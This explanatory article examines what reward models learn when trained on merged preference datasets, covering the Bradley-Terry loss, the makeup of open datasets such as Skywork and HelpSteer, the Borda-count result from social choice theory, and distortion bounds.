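# What a reward model represents when trained on mixed preference sources

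## What is a reward model, and what goes into a mixed preference dataset?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to measure how good the answer is. Chatbot developers need this number when no rule can check the answer, such as when judging whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. To create the training data, people, or increasingly language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores reproduce those picks as closely as possible.

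Few teams collect all of these picks themselves. Open reward models commonly train on a mixture, a training set that merges records from several sources. A source is any origin of labels that can differ from another, such as a group of annotators, a set of labeling instructions, a website, or an AI judge. The merged records usually don't show which source they came from. A single score then has to represent the preferences of paid annotators in Brazil, Reddit voters, and another team's language model, and it isn't obvious what that score means. To interpret it, we need to know how training turns picks into scores and what the mixture contains.

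### From a pick to a score

The basic training record is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the preferred one. To learn from it, one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the idea that every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the number e raised to a score r, and the probability becomes:

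P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function (σ) of the difference r(A) − r(B), called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives it 73%, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%.

The scores come from a language model. Builders take an existing one (the base model), attach a small layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, and train the whole thing to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

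loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For example, a prompt might ask how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is "Six minutes, then cold water." Answer B is four paragraphs on the history of the breakfast egg. The annotator picks A, but the half-trained model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The margin is −1, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient proportional to the model's error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If the two scores have swapped some steps later, the margin is +1, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and the error has shrunk to 0.27. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little.

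The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Because the two answers always belong to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a higher score for the egg answer than for a poem written for another prompt doesn't show that the egg answer is better.

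The formula also contains only a prompt and two answers, with no term for who chose between them. Lambert's derivation has "a judge" choosing between two items, while a mixed dataset can have thousands of judges, some of them machines.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested seven alternatives to this loss, some of which require a minimum margin between the two answers' scores. None beat the plain version's average on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The closest came within 0.1 points, so the choice of loss may matter little.

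In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the language model toward higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It therefore learns an implicit reward, which one can compute by comparing an answer's probability under the trained model and the starting model.

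### Three choices behind every dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as three draws, one after the other: a prompt, then two answers given the prompt, then a label given the prompt and the answers. In symbols:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, answers)

Each factor reflects somebody's decision, and open datasets differ in all of them.

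The prompts in a preference dataset can come from people, language models, or both. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 crowdworkers write their own prompts. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in the participant's community would dispute. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset from annotators' own prompts and 1,146 prompts from a Llama model instructed to avoid politics, physical health and several other sensitive subjects. For Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets, a language model receives only the opening of a conversation and generates both the user's question and the answer.

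The choice of answers gets less attention but matters at least as much, because annotators can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers they see. PRISM's participants saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models, all instructed to stay within 50 words. Community Alignment's annotators also saw four, but from a single model instructed to make its answers represent diverse values. Both groups received the same request to talk about something that reflected their values. Movva and colleagues found that the two answers in a PRISM pair tend to differ in style, in tone, and in whether the model engages with a topic like abortion at all, while those in Community Alignment are fairly constant in style and vary in content.

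Zhang and colleagues measured this using PRISM's prompts and three sets of answers: repeated samples from one model, the original answers from 21 models, and answers from one model asked for diverse values. An AI judge labeled every set by the same rule, for example "prefer the more traditional answer", and the team trained Llama models on the results. After fine-tuning and DPO, the 70-billion-parameter model was compared on traditional values with the same model before this training. It won 50% of comparisons when trained on the first set, 53% with the second and 82% with the third. The absolute figures call for caution because the same AI judge graded the trained models. The difference between the sets is hard to dismiss, though, because only the answers changed.

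Preference datasets also differ in how annotators are told to judge answers. Community Alignment's instructions told them to rely on their own opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." PRISM gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check each pair against a written guideline specific to that pair. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves. The team concedes that this structured protocol may fail to capture minority preferences. Both approaches produce records in the same format, with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

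### The main open sources

Eight sources recur often. HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic and takes its name from "helpful and harmless". LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare chatbots. Stanford Human Preferences draws on Reddit users' votes on one another's comments. UltraFeedback consists of AI judgments, meaning labels from a language model instead of a person. The chipmaker Nvidia made HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3; *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes HelpSteer3 as human-annotated data across tasks and languages. The figures below for the HelpSteer sets come from Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, and those for HH-RLHF come from Zhang and colleagues.

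| Source | Who labeled | Under what instruction | Form and number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 annotators | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness | One of two answers; 169,352 comparisons |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | No rubric | Votes between two chatbots' answers; the total grows with use |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | None; everyday voting | Votes on comments, turned into pairs |
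| UltraFeedback | A language model | Written criteria | AI ratings, turned into pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Human annotators | Rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | Five ratings per answer; about 10,000 pairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators | Say which answer is better, and by how much | Scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie; about 40,000 pairs |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | No guidelines on what is good | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100; 27,172 rated sets of answers |
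| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | Own opinion only | Best of four answers; 233,319 choices |

The counts in the last column measure different things. In Community Alignment, a person who picks the best of four answers ranks it above the other three, so each choice can become three preference pairs, and the whole dataset can become about 700,000. In PRISM, four different slider scores rank all four answers and can become six pairs. Whoever merges these sources decides how many pairs to extract from each, which changes how much weight each source carries even though the underlying judgments stay the same.

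The annotator pools differ just as much, both in who the people are and in how they were recruited. HH-RLHF's annotators made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each, while the median annotator made 67 in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so they cannot contain disagreement about a given prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated.

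### What released mixtures are made of

Liu and colleagues assembled their Skywork-Reward set in 2024 from seven public datasets. It is worth taking apart because so much descends from it. In 2025 the same group looked at the top 20 models on RewardBench and found that 16 either used the group's own earlier model as a base, directly or indirectly, or had trained on highly similar data. The original release had 81,973 pairs:

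| Part | Pairs | Share | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Human safety labels plus a rule |

Nearly three quarters of the labels in this dataset come from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. It scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from larger ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of the weaker models' datasets to correct it. They then kept the top 30% of pairs in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else. The smallest model's dataset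 shrank from 98,000 pairs to 42. Half of the remaining Magpie pairs are about mathematics.

HelpSteer2, less than a tenth of the set, is the only part in which people judged the quality of the answers. The other human row, WildGuardMix, has labels for whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Liu and colleagues derived preferences from these labels by rule, preferring refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones, so no person compared the two answers. They also kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, because the full subset reduced general performance more than it improved safety.

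A reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 92.5 on RewardBench when trained on the filtered Skywork set and 86.9 when trained on Preference 700K, a mixture more than eight times as large. But Liu and colleagues themselves reported a year later that RewardBench gains from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to other benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues trained the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of Nvidia reasoning models, on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 (12%) come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 (44%) from HelpSteer3, both of which are human-labelled. By subtraction, the team generated the remaining pairs, roughly 36,000 (44%). To make each one, a language model rewrote a prompt so that it drifted slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the altered prompt, a weaker model answered the original, and the team labelled the weaker model's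 answer as the chosen one. The team used the stronger model for the rejected answer because the pair would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. This is a sensible way to build hard examples, but the label follows from the construction and not from anyone's preference. The paper nevertheless describes the training data as "pairwise human preference data".

Some mixtures also contain other mixtures. Preference 700K merges eight sources, including HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback and the first HelpSteer. Language models wrote about 90% of its answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels, according to *Skywork-Reward*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the earlier Skywork set as its seed, added Preference 700K, then gathered 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources and kept 26 million after filtering. More than 99% of the 40 million contain prompts or answers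 written by language models. The paper breaks the collection down by task and language but not by source.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used nested datasets, to train a reward model that writes a critique before it picks a winner. Of their 60,000 pairs, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and carry human critiques. The other 48,000 come from a pool that combines the Skywork set, HH-RLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and three collections for code, mathematics and creative writing. Because the Skywork set includes HelpSteer2 data, a rating from 2024 can reach a model of October 2026 even though HelpSteer2 isn't listed among the model's sources.

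### What merging throws away

In ordinary reward model training, each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, though most of the sources originally contained more information.

Merging preference datasets usually removes the annotator's identity first. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous participant with a detailed profile, and Community Alignment includes annotator IDs. HH-RLHF has no breakdown by annotator, so a builder who wanted to keep that column would have to leave it blank for HH-RLHF, and it is unclear what to enter for ArmoRM. Merging also removes annotators' reasons. Community Alignment's annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use explanations. The Skywork set reduces HelpSteer2's five ratings to one comparison of helpfulness, so the preferred answer can be the less correct one.

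The same step also discards the strength of each preference. On PRISM's slider, 90 against 20 is a strong preference and 61 against 60 is a very weak one, yet both become "chosen" and "rejected". HelpSteer3 preferences of strength 3 and strength 1 also become indistinguishable. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because ratings can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, so the conversion removes some noise along with the information. Training doesn't strictly require discarding preference strength. Lambert lists a variant of the training objective that includes a preference margin, but the Skywork and Nemotron-Cascade reward models used the plain form.

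The loss requires one answer in each pair to be marked as better, so it can't use a tie directly. Wang and colleagues removed every HelpSteer3 pair with a score of 0, about 4,000 of 40,000, and Liu and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which one answer had a higher helpfulness rating. Without ties, the data has no examples of two different answers being equally good, so the reward model can still score such answers far apart. A tied pair could instead be entered twice, once in each order, which makes the combined loss smallest when both answers get the same score.

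Removing duplicates can erase even the number of votes. Before training, *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept only one copy of records with the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. If nine people prefer answer A to answer B and one prefers B, the nine identical records collapse into one. The tenth record stays because its chosen and rejected answers are swapped, so the nine-to-one vote enters the next stage of the pipeline as one to one.

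## What does training compute when the sources disagree?

If a mixed dataset no longer records who labeled what, two annotators who disagree look the same in the data as one annotator who is inconsistent. The Bradley-Terry model describes the inconsistent annotator, whose choices vary randomly around a single hidden scale of quality. When annotators want different things, no such scale exists. The loss still has a minimum, though, and training still moves the score toward it, so the score must represent something. In an idealized case, we can work out what it represents with a few lines of algebra.

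Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example. The labeling instruction is another: in HH-RLHF, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and a merged record doesn't show which. Even the day of the week would count, if it affected the choice. They write u(a, z) for the utility of answer a in hidden context z. The training data then reveals only one thing about a pair of answers:

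P(a over b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counted as half

A 60% share for answer a could come from annotators who all find the two answers nearly equal, or from a larger group that is certain that a is better and a smaller group that is certain that b is.

### Matching total wins

Take one prompt with a fixed set of candidate answers. Suppose that every pair of candidates comes up equally often, that there are unlimited labels, and that each answer can have whatever score fits best. The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all labels, is then

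L(r) = − Σ P(x over y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all ordered pairs of different answers.

Consider the score of one answer, x. A win over y pushes r(x) up by 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)), and a loss pushes it down by σ(r(x) − r(y)). Since x wins with frequency P(x over y), the average push from y is P(x over y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)). The loss reaches its minimum when the pushes from all opponents cancel out, which gives the first-order condition:

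Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x over y), summed over all opponents y, for every answer x.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for x, and the right side is the number x actually gets. The condition requires the model to match each answer's total, but not to be right about any particular pair.

To get the ranking, we add to both sides a comparison of x with itself, counted as half a win, so that both sums run over the whole candidate set. The left side is then the function Σ σ(t − r(y)), evaluated at t = r(x). This function is the same for every answer and increases with t, so one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has more actual wins.

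An answer's average win rate against the other candidates is its Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule. The main theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that, with evenly sampled pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count. This also holds with the usual penalty on large scores, because the penalty only adds another term that rises with r(x). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

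### An answer that beats every rival and still comes second

Suppose 60% of the labels come from a pool that ranks A over B over C, and 40% from a pool that ranks B over C over A. Both pools label all three pairs without mistakes. The last column gives the scores that solve the first-order condition, with C's score set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Reward |
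|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 0.00 |

B gets the top reward although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Borda's original points system gives the same order. With two points for a first place and one for a second, 100 annotators give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40. The fitted model predicts a 58% chance that an annotator prefers B to A, but the true figure is 40%. Its predictions for the other two pairs are also off by 18 percentage points, and the errors cancel when each answer's predicted chances of being preferred are added up.

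Suppose the first pool ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the second ranks them B, C, A. If the first pool's share is p, A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A leads only when p exceeds two thirds. At p = 0.6, B leads, but A would beat B 60 to 40 if C were removed. Including C therefore changes which of the two leads, even though neither pool ranks C first.

A would win under majority rule because it beats each rival 60 to 40. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Borda's failure to pick it among the defects that reward models inherit. Builders can get majority rule by first holding a vote on each pair and then training only on the results. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win. Here A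 wins two, B wins one and C wins none.

Removing duplicate records, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* did, amounts to another rule for combining preferences. It leaves one record in each direction for every contested pair, so A ties with B and C, while B still beats C. B then ranks first even if the pool that favors A supplies 99% of the labels.

B is not obviously the wrong winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, which makes sense for a chatbot that has to serve everyone. They also give the standard objection that the rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Builders who choose the Bradley-Terry loss are choosing a voting rule, though few would describe it that way.

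### How often each pair appears

Real datasets don't sample pairs evenly. Write n(x, y) for the number of comparisons between x and y, and the condition becomes

Σ n(x, y) · [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x over y)] = 0, summed over all opponents y, for every answer x.

If the two pools stay the same, with 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 1,000 of A with C, the lead changes between A and B at about 333 comparisons of B with C. At that point A and B have equal scores, so the model predicts 500 wins for A over B, which is 100 too few. To match A's total wins, it has to predict 100 too many for A over C, or 700 instead of 600. B has the same score as A, so the model also gives B a 70% chance against C, 30 points below its true rate of 100%. Because the model predicts 100 too many wins for B over A, it has to predict 100 too few for B over C, which takes about 333 comparisons at a shortfall of 30 wins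 per 100.

So A leads when there are fewer than 333 comparisons of B with C, even though no one's preferences have changed. With 100 comparisons, A leads by 0.24.

The labeling format alone can change these counts. If all the annotators rate the three answers on a slider, as in PRISM, each person's ratings become three pairs, and B wins as before. If the same people only pick the best answer, as in Community Alignment (which shows four), 60% pick A and 40% pick B. Each pick becomes two pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others. C never wins a comparison, so its score drops as far as training allows and it no longer affects how A and B rank, which leaves A ahead of B by 60 to 40. Merging a slider dataset with a best-of-four dataset therefore mixes two voting rules as well as two groups of people.

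*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the weighting in general form. Apart from a constant, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label shares, averaged over the compared pairs. This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears, so where one score per answer can't fit every pair, the error falls on the rare pairs.

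More data doesn't help with that. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues recovered the best-fitting scores about equally well whether or not the data obeyed the Bradley-Terry assumption. But the predicted preference shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data obeyed the assumption and 6.6 when it didn't.

A good fit doesn't show that the score reflects anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits whenever the chosen and rejected answers come from two independent generators. The ideal score for an answer is then the logarithm of the probability that the "chosen" generator produces it divided by the probability that the "rejected" generator does. The synthetic pairs in Nemotron-Cascade have roughly this form. The chosen answer is a weaker model's response to the prompt, and the rejected answer is a stronger model's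 response to an altered version of it. On those pairs, the score would measure how much an answer resembles the weaker model's work on the original prompt.

### Average utility

Developers who maximize a reward often hope to maximize users' average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college admissions chatbot to show how this can fail. Its customers say whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

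Suppose that the mention lowers utility by 1 point for each of the 80% with high incomes and raises it by 20 points for each of the others. It then raises average utility by 3.2 points, but four out of five labels are against it.

The reward can get the order of answers wrong even when the majority is right about every pair, as an example constructed by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Answer A is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer B is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and answer C is worth 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair. But B has the highest Borda count, and therefore the highest reward, because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

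Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of the candidates, then averages over people. A person's top answer therefore counts the same whether it changes their life or is only slightly better than the alternatives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number in every context. An option above 0.8 had a utility of twice its number in half of the contexts and zero in the other half, so its average utility still equaled its number. The learned scores closely followed Borda count rather than average utility. The Borda formula ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4.

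This flattening can also protect users. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The two orders sometimes agree. For each answer, take the gap between its utility in a given context and its average utility. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that if these gaps are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution (plus a mild technical condition), the reward ranks answers by average utility. This covers ordinary noise, such as annotators who misjudge every answer by similar random amounts. It doesn't cover the Pell Grant example, where opinions differ far more about one answer than about the others. Mixed sources probably violate the same-distribution condition too, since people disagree more about an answer on abortion than about one on boiling eggs.

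In general, even a cleverer algorithm can't recover average utility from the same labels. The proof of Theorem 3.4 uses only two answers, a and b, and two populations. Answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50-50 between a and b, so even unlimited labels can't distinguish them. Any algorithm must therefore rank the answers the same way for both populations, and that ranking is wrong for one of them.

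In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the error can also be arbitrarily large. Each annotator in their model chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. In one population, everyone values b at 0.69 more than a, and b wins two thirds of the time. In another, half the annotators value b at 13.8 more than a and the other half value it at 0.69 less. The average advantage of b is about 6.6 in this second population, yet b still wins two thirds of the time. More extreme examples can make the gap between the two populations' averages as large as one likes.

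Merging preference sources usually deletes the record of which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population. Applying those results requires that record.

### How much utility training can lose

No method can match average utility exactly, but one could come close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the gap with a ratio called distortion, which is the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves. (A policy is a language model viewed as a way of choosing answers.) A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility that was possible. The paper's bounds on distortion are for the worst-case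 population, so they are a poor guide to a typical one.

In this model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user picks x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that users pick the answer they value more with greater consistency. At β = 4.6, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 99% of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

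(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.34 at β = 4.6. The proof sets a small minority who value one special answer at 1 against a majority who value each of the others slightly. The group sizes make every pair split 50-50, so nothing in the labels points to the special answer, even though its average utility is the highest by exactly this factor.

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward does worse. With no limit on how far it can move the language model, its distortion is at most the square of that expression, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, this distortion is at least roughly β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

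In practice, developers limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, and the worst case then grows exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues show why with an example of three answers, a, b and c. Most people value c highly, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost every comparison that involves a or b is against c, and both usually lose. But b gets the minority's votes and loses slightly less often, so it receives a higher reward than a. This does no harm if the model can move to c. If the starting model almost never writes c, the limit keeps c out of reach, and training favors b over a even though most people don't value b at all.

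That example requires c to appear in the comparisons far more often than the starting model writes it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF gets when the two frequencies match. The frequencies usually won't match in open mixtures, because other models wrote most of the answers.

RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for LMArena's leaderboard, which fits the same Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

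Nash learning from human feedback reaches the unavoidable minimum in all of these settings. Without using a score, it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the example with two pools, it would choose A. The guarantee covers only the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to subgroups.

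### Near-duplicate answers

Because Borda count averages over opponents, it depends on how many versions of each opponent the dataset contains. In the example with two pools, adding a second copy of C raises B's average win rate from 0.7 to 0.8 and leaves A's at 0.6. The share A's pool must exceed for A to score above B rises from two thirds to three quarters, and with nine copies of C it rises to ten elevenths.

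Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard training method isn't robust to such clones. In their example, a population of three types, answer a initially ranks first. Answer b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c only 45% of the time. Adding a copy of c therefore raises b relative to a, and b moves into first place.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested this with text. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored romance highest, while one trained on data with extra near-copies scored art highest. The researchers caution that the setup is artificial and that they don't know how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

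Language models write most of the answers in open mixtures, and repeated samples from one model tend to resemble each other. Deleting exact copies leaves paraphrases in the data. Procaccia and colleagues instead give less weight to answers that have close neighbors. This kept the scores for Paris roughly stable. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody then has to decide what counts as close.

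### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count rewards tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators can have a reason to lie.

In the example, the 60% pool prefers A, but B wins. The pool's members already rank A first, so they can't raise its win rate, but they can lower B's by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If they all do so, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and A wins with 0.6. Just over a third of them would be enough to make A win. The false labels are all on comparisons between B and C, so someone who checks only the comparisons with A would find nothing odd.

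The other pool can respond by claiming to prefer C to B as well, since its members prefer C to A and B can no longer come first. C then wins every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, an average of 0.7, and gets the top reward even though every annotator truly prefers B to C.

This kind of tactic requires some knowledge of how the other annotators will vote and a stake in the result. A crowdworker paid by the comparison probably has neither, but a company whose chatbot competes on a public voting site might have both. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from voting theory and don't report a case of anyone acting on it.

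### What changes with a real reward model

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. In a neural network, all scores depend on the same parameters, so raising one answer's score changes others. Suppose a simplified reward model could use only an answer's length. If people usually prefer the longer answer, the model will score longer answers higher in every pair, even one where everybody prefers the shorter answer.

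Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a trained reward model can misorder a pair of answers on which all annotators agree, even when it could represent the correct order. In their setting, the model and every annotator score answers by a weighted sum of the same fixed features, so any single annotator's weights would order such a pair correctly. Yet for the Bradley-Terry loss and many other losses, there are populations of annotators for which the best-fitting weights get the order wrong. Halpern and colleagues explain that the loss fits all comparisons at once, so common or large differences between answers can override a rare difference on which everyone agrees. They add that later work extends the result to richer models.

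*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) narrows down when unanimity fails. With three answers whose features don't lie on one line, and with full comparison data, a weighted sum can produce any set of score differences, so unanimity holds. If the size of the weights is limited, unanimity can fail even with a single annotator, because fitting the most common kinds of comparison uses up most of the allowed weight. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a suitable reweighting of the loss restores unanimity, but none of these proofs establishes how often large reward models violate it.

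The data is also far sparser than the theorem assumes. In a typical dataset, each answer appears in one pair with one label, so it has no meaningful average win rate. The network has to group similar answers to different prompts, and any averaging happens within those groups. The algebra doesn't determine which answers the network groups together.

Coverage then matters as much as quantity. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a Skywork reward model:

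| Training data | Agreement with the test labels | Average margin | Coverage of the test comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 78.4% | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | 74.8% | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 10.8 | 3.3 |

The coverage figure measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. HH-RLHF produced larger margins than the Reddit votes, but it covered the test comparisons less well and predicted them less accurately. A large margin can therefore accompany an inaccurate prediction when the test pairs differ from the training pairs.

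Mixtures most clearly break the assumption that the same blend of annotators labels every pair, because each source in a merged dataset has its own prompts and answers. This sometimes helps, since the prompt can reveal the source. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's prompts largely reveal which instruction applied, so the context is only partly hidden.

Merging the data can also create contradictions that no annotator holds. Suppose the first of the two pools labels only comparisons of A with B, the second labels the other two pairs, and each pair is compared equally often. The first pool always picks A over B. The second always picks B over C, and C over A. Each pool has a consistent ranking, but the merged preferences form a cycle. Every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all three get the same reward.

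## Do open preference datasets contradict one another?

The two pools in that cycle are imaginary. Two real datasets rarely contain the same prompt with the same two answers, so their labels can seldom be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore compared the traits of winning answers. If jokes tend to win in one dataset and lose in another, a reward model trained on both gets conflicting evidence about jokes.

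The study covered LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit votes in Stanford Human Preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. It excluded non-English conversations and questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, leaving mostly matters on which people can reasonably differ.

### How to find out what wins

Movva and colleagues extracted their list of traits from the data. A researcher could instead list suspected traits, such as length or politeness, and count how often each one is preferred, but this would only find traits that someone thought to list.

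They first turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result encodes how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly. They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each dataset. This small neural network rebuilds each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four at a time, which pushes each feature toward a kind of difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of the trait and negative when answer B does.

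For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then used the description to judge which answer had more of the trait in each of 300 other pairs. The team kept a description only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values.

The preference labels enter only in the last step. For each feature z, a logistic regression estimates

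P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Without ℓ, any trait that is common in long answers would get credit for people's liking of length. The team reports each effect as a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that an answer wins when it has more of the trait than its rival, minus its chance when the rival has more, with length held constant. If a trait changes the win rate by −20 points, an answer with that trait wins about 40% of otherwise even pairs.

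The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset can measure. The regression shows which of the measurable differences annotators favor.

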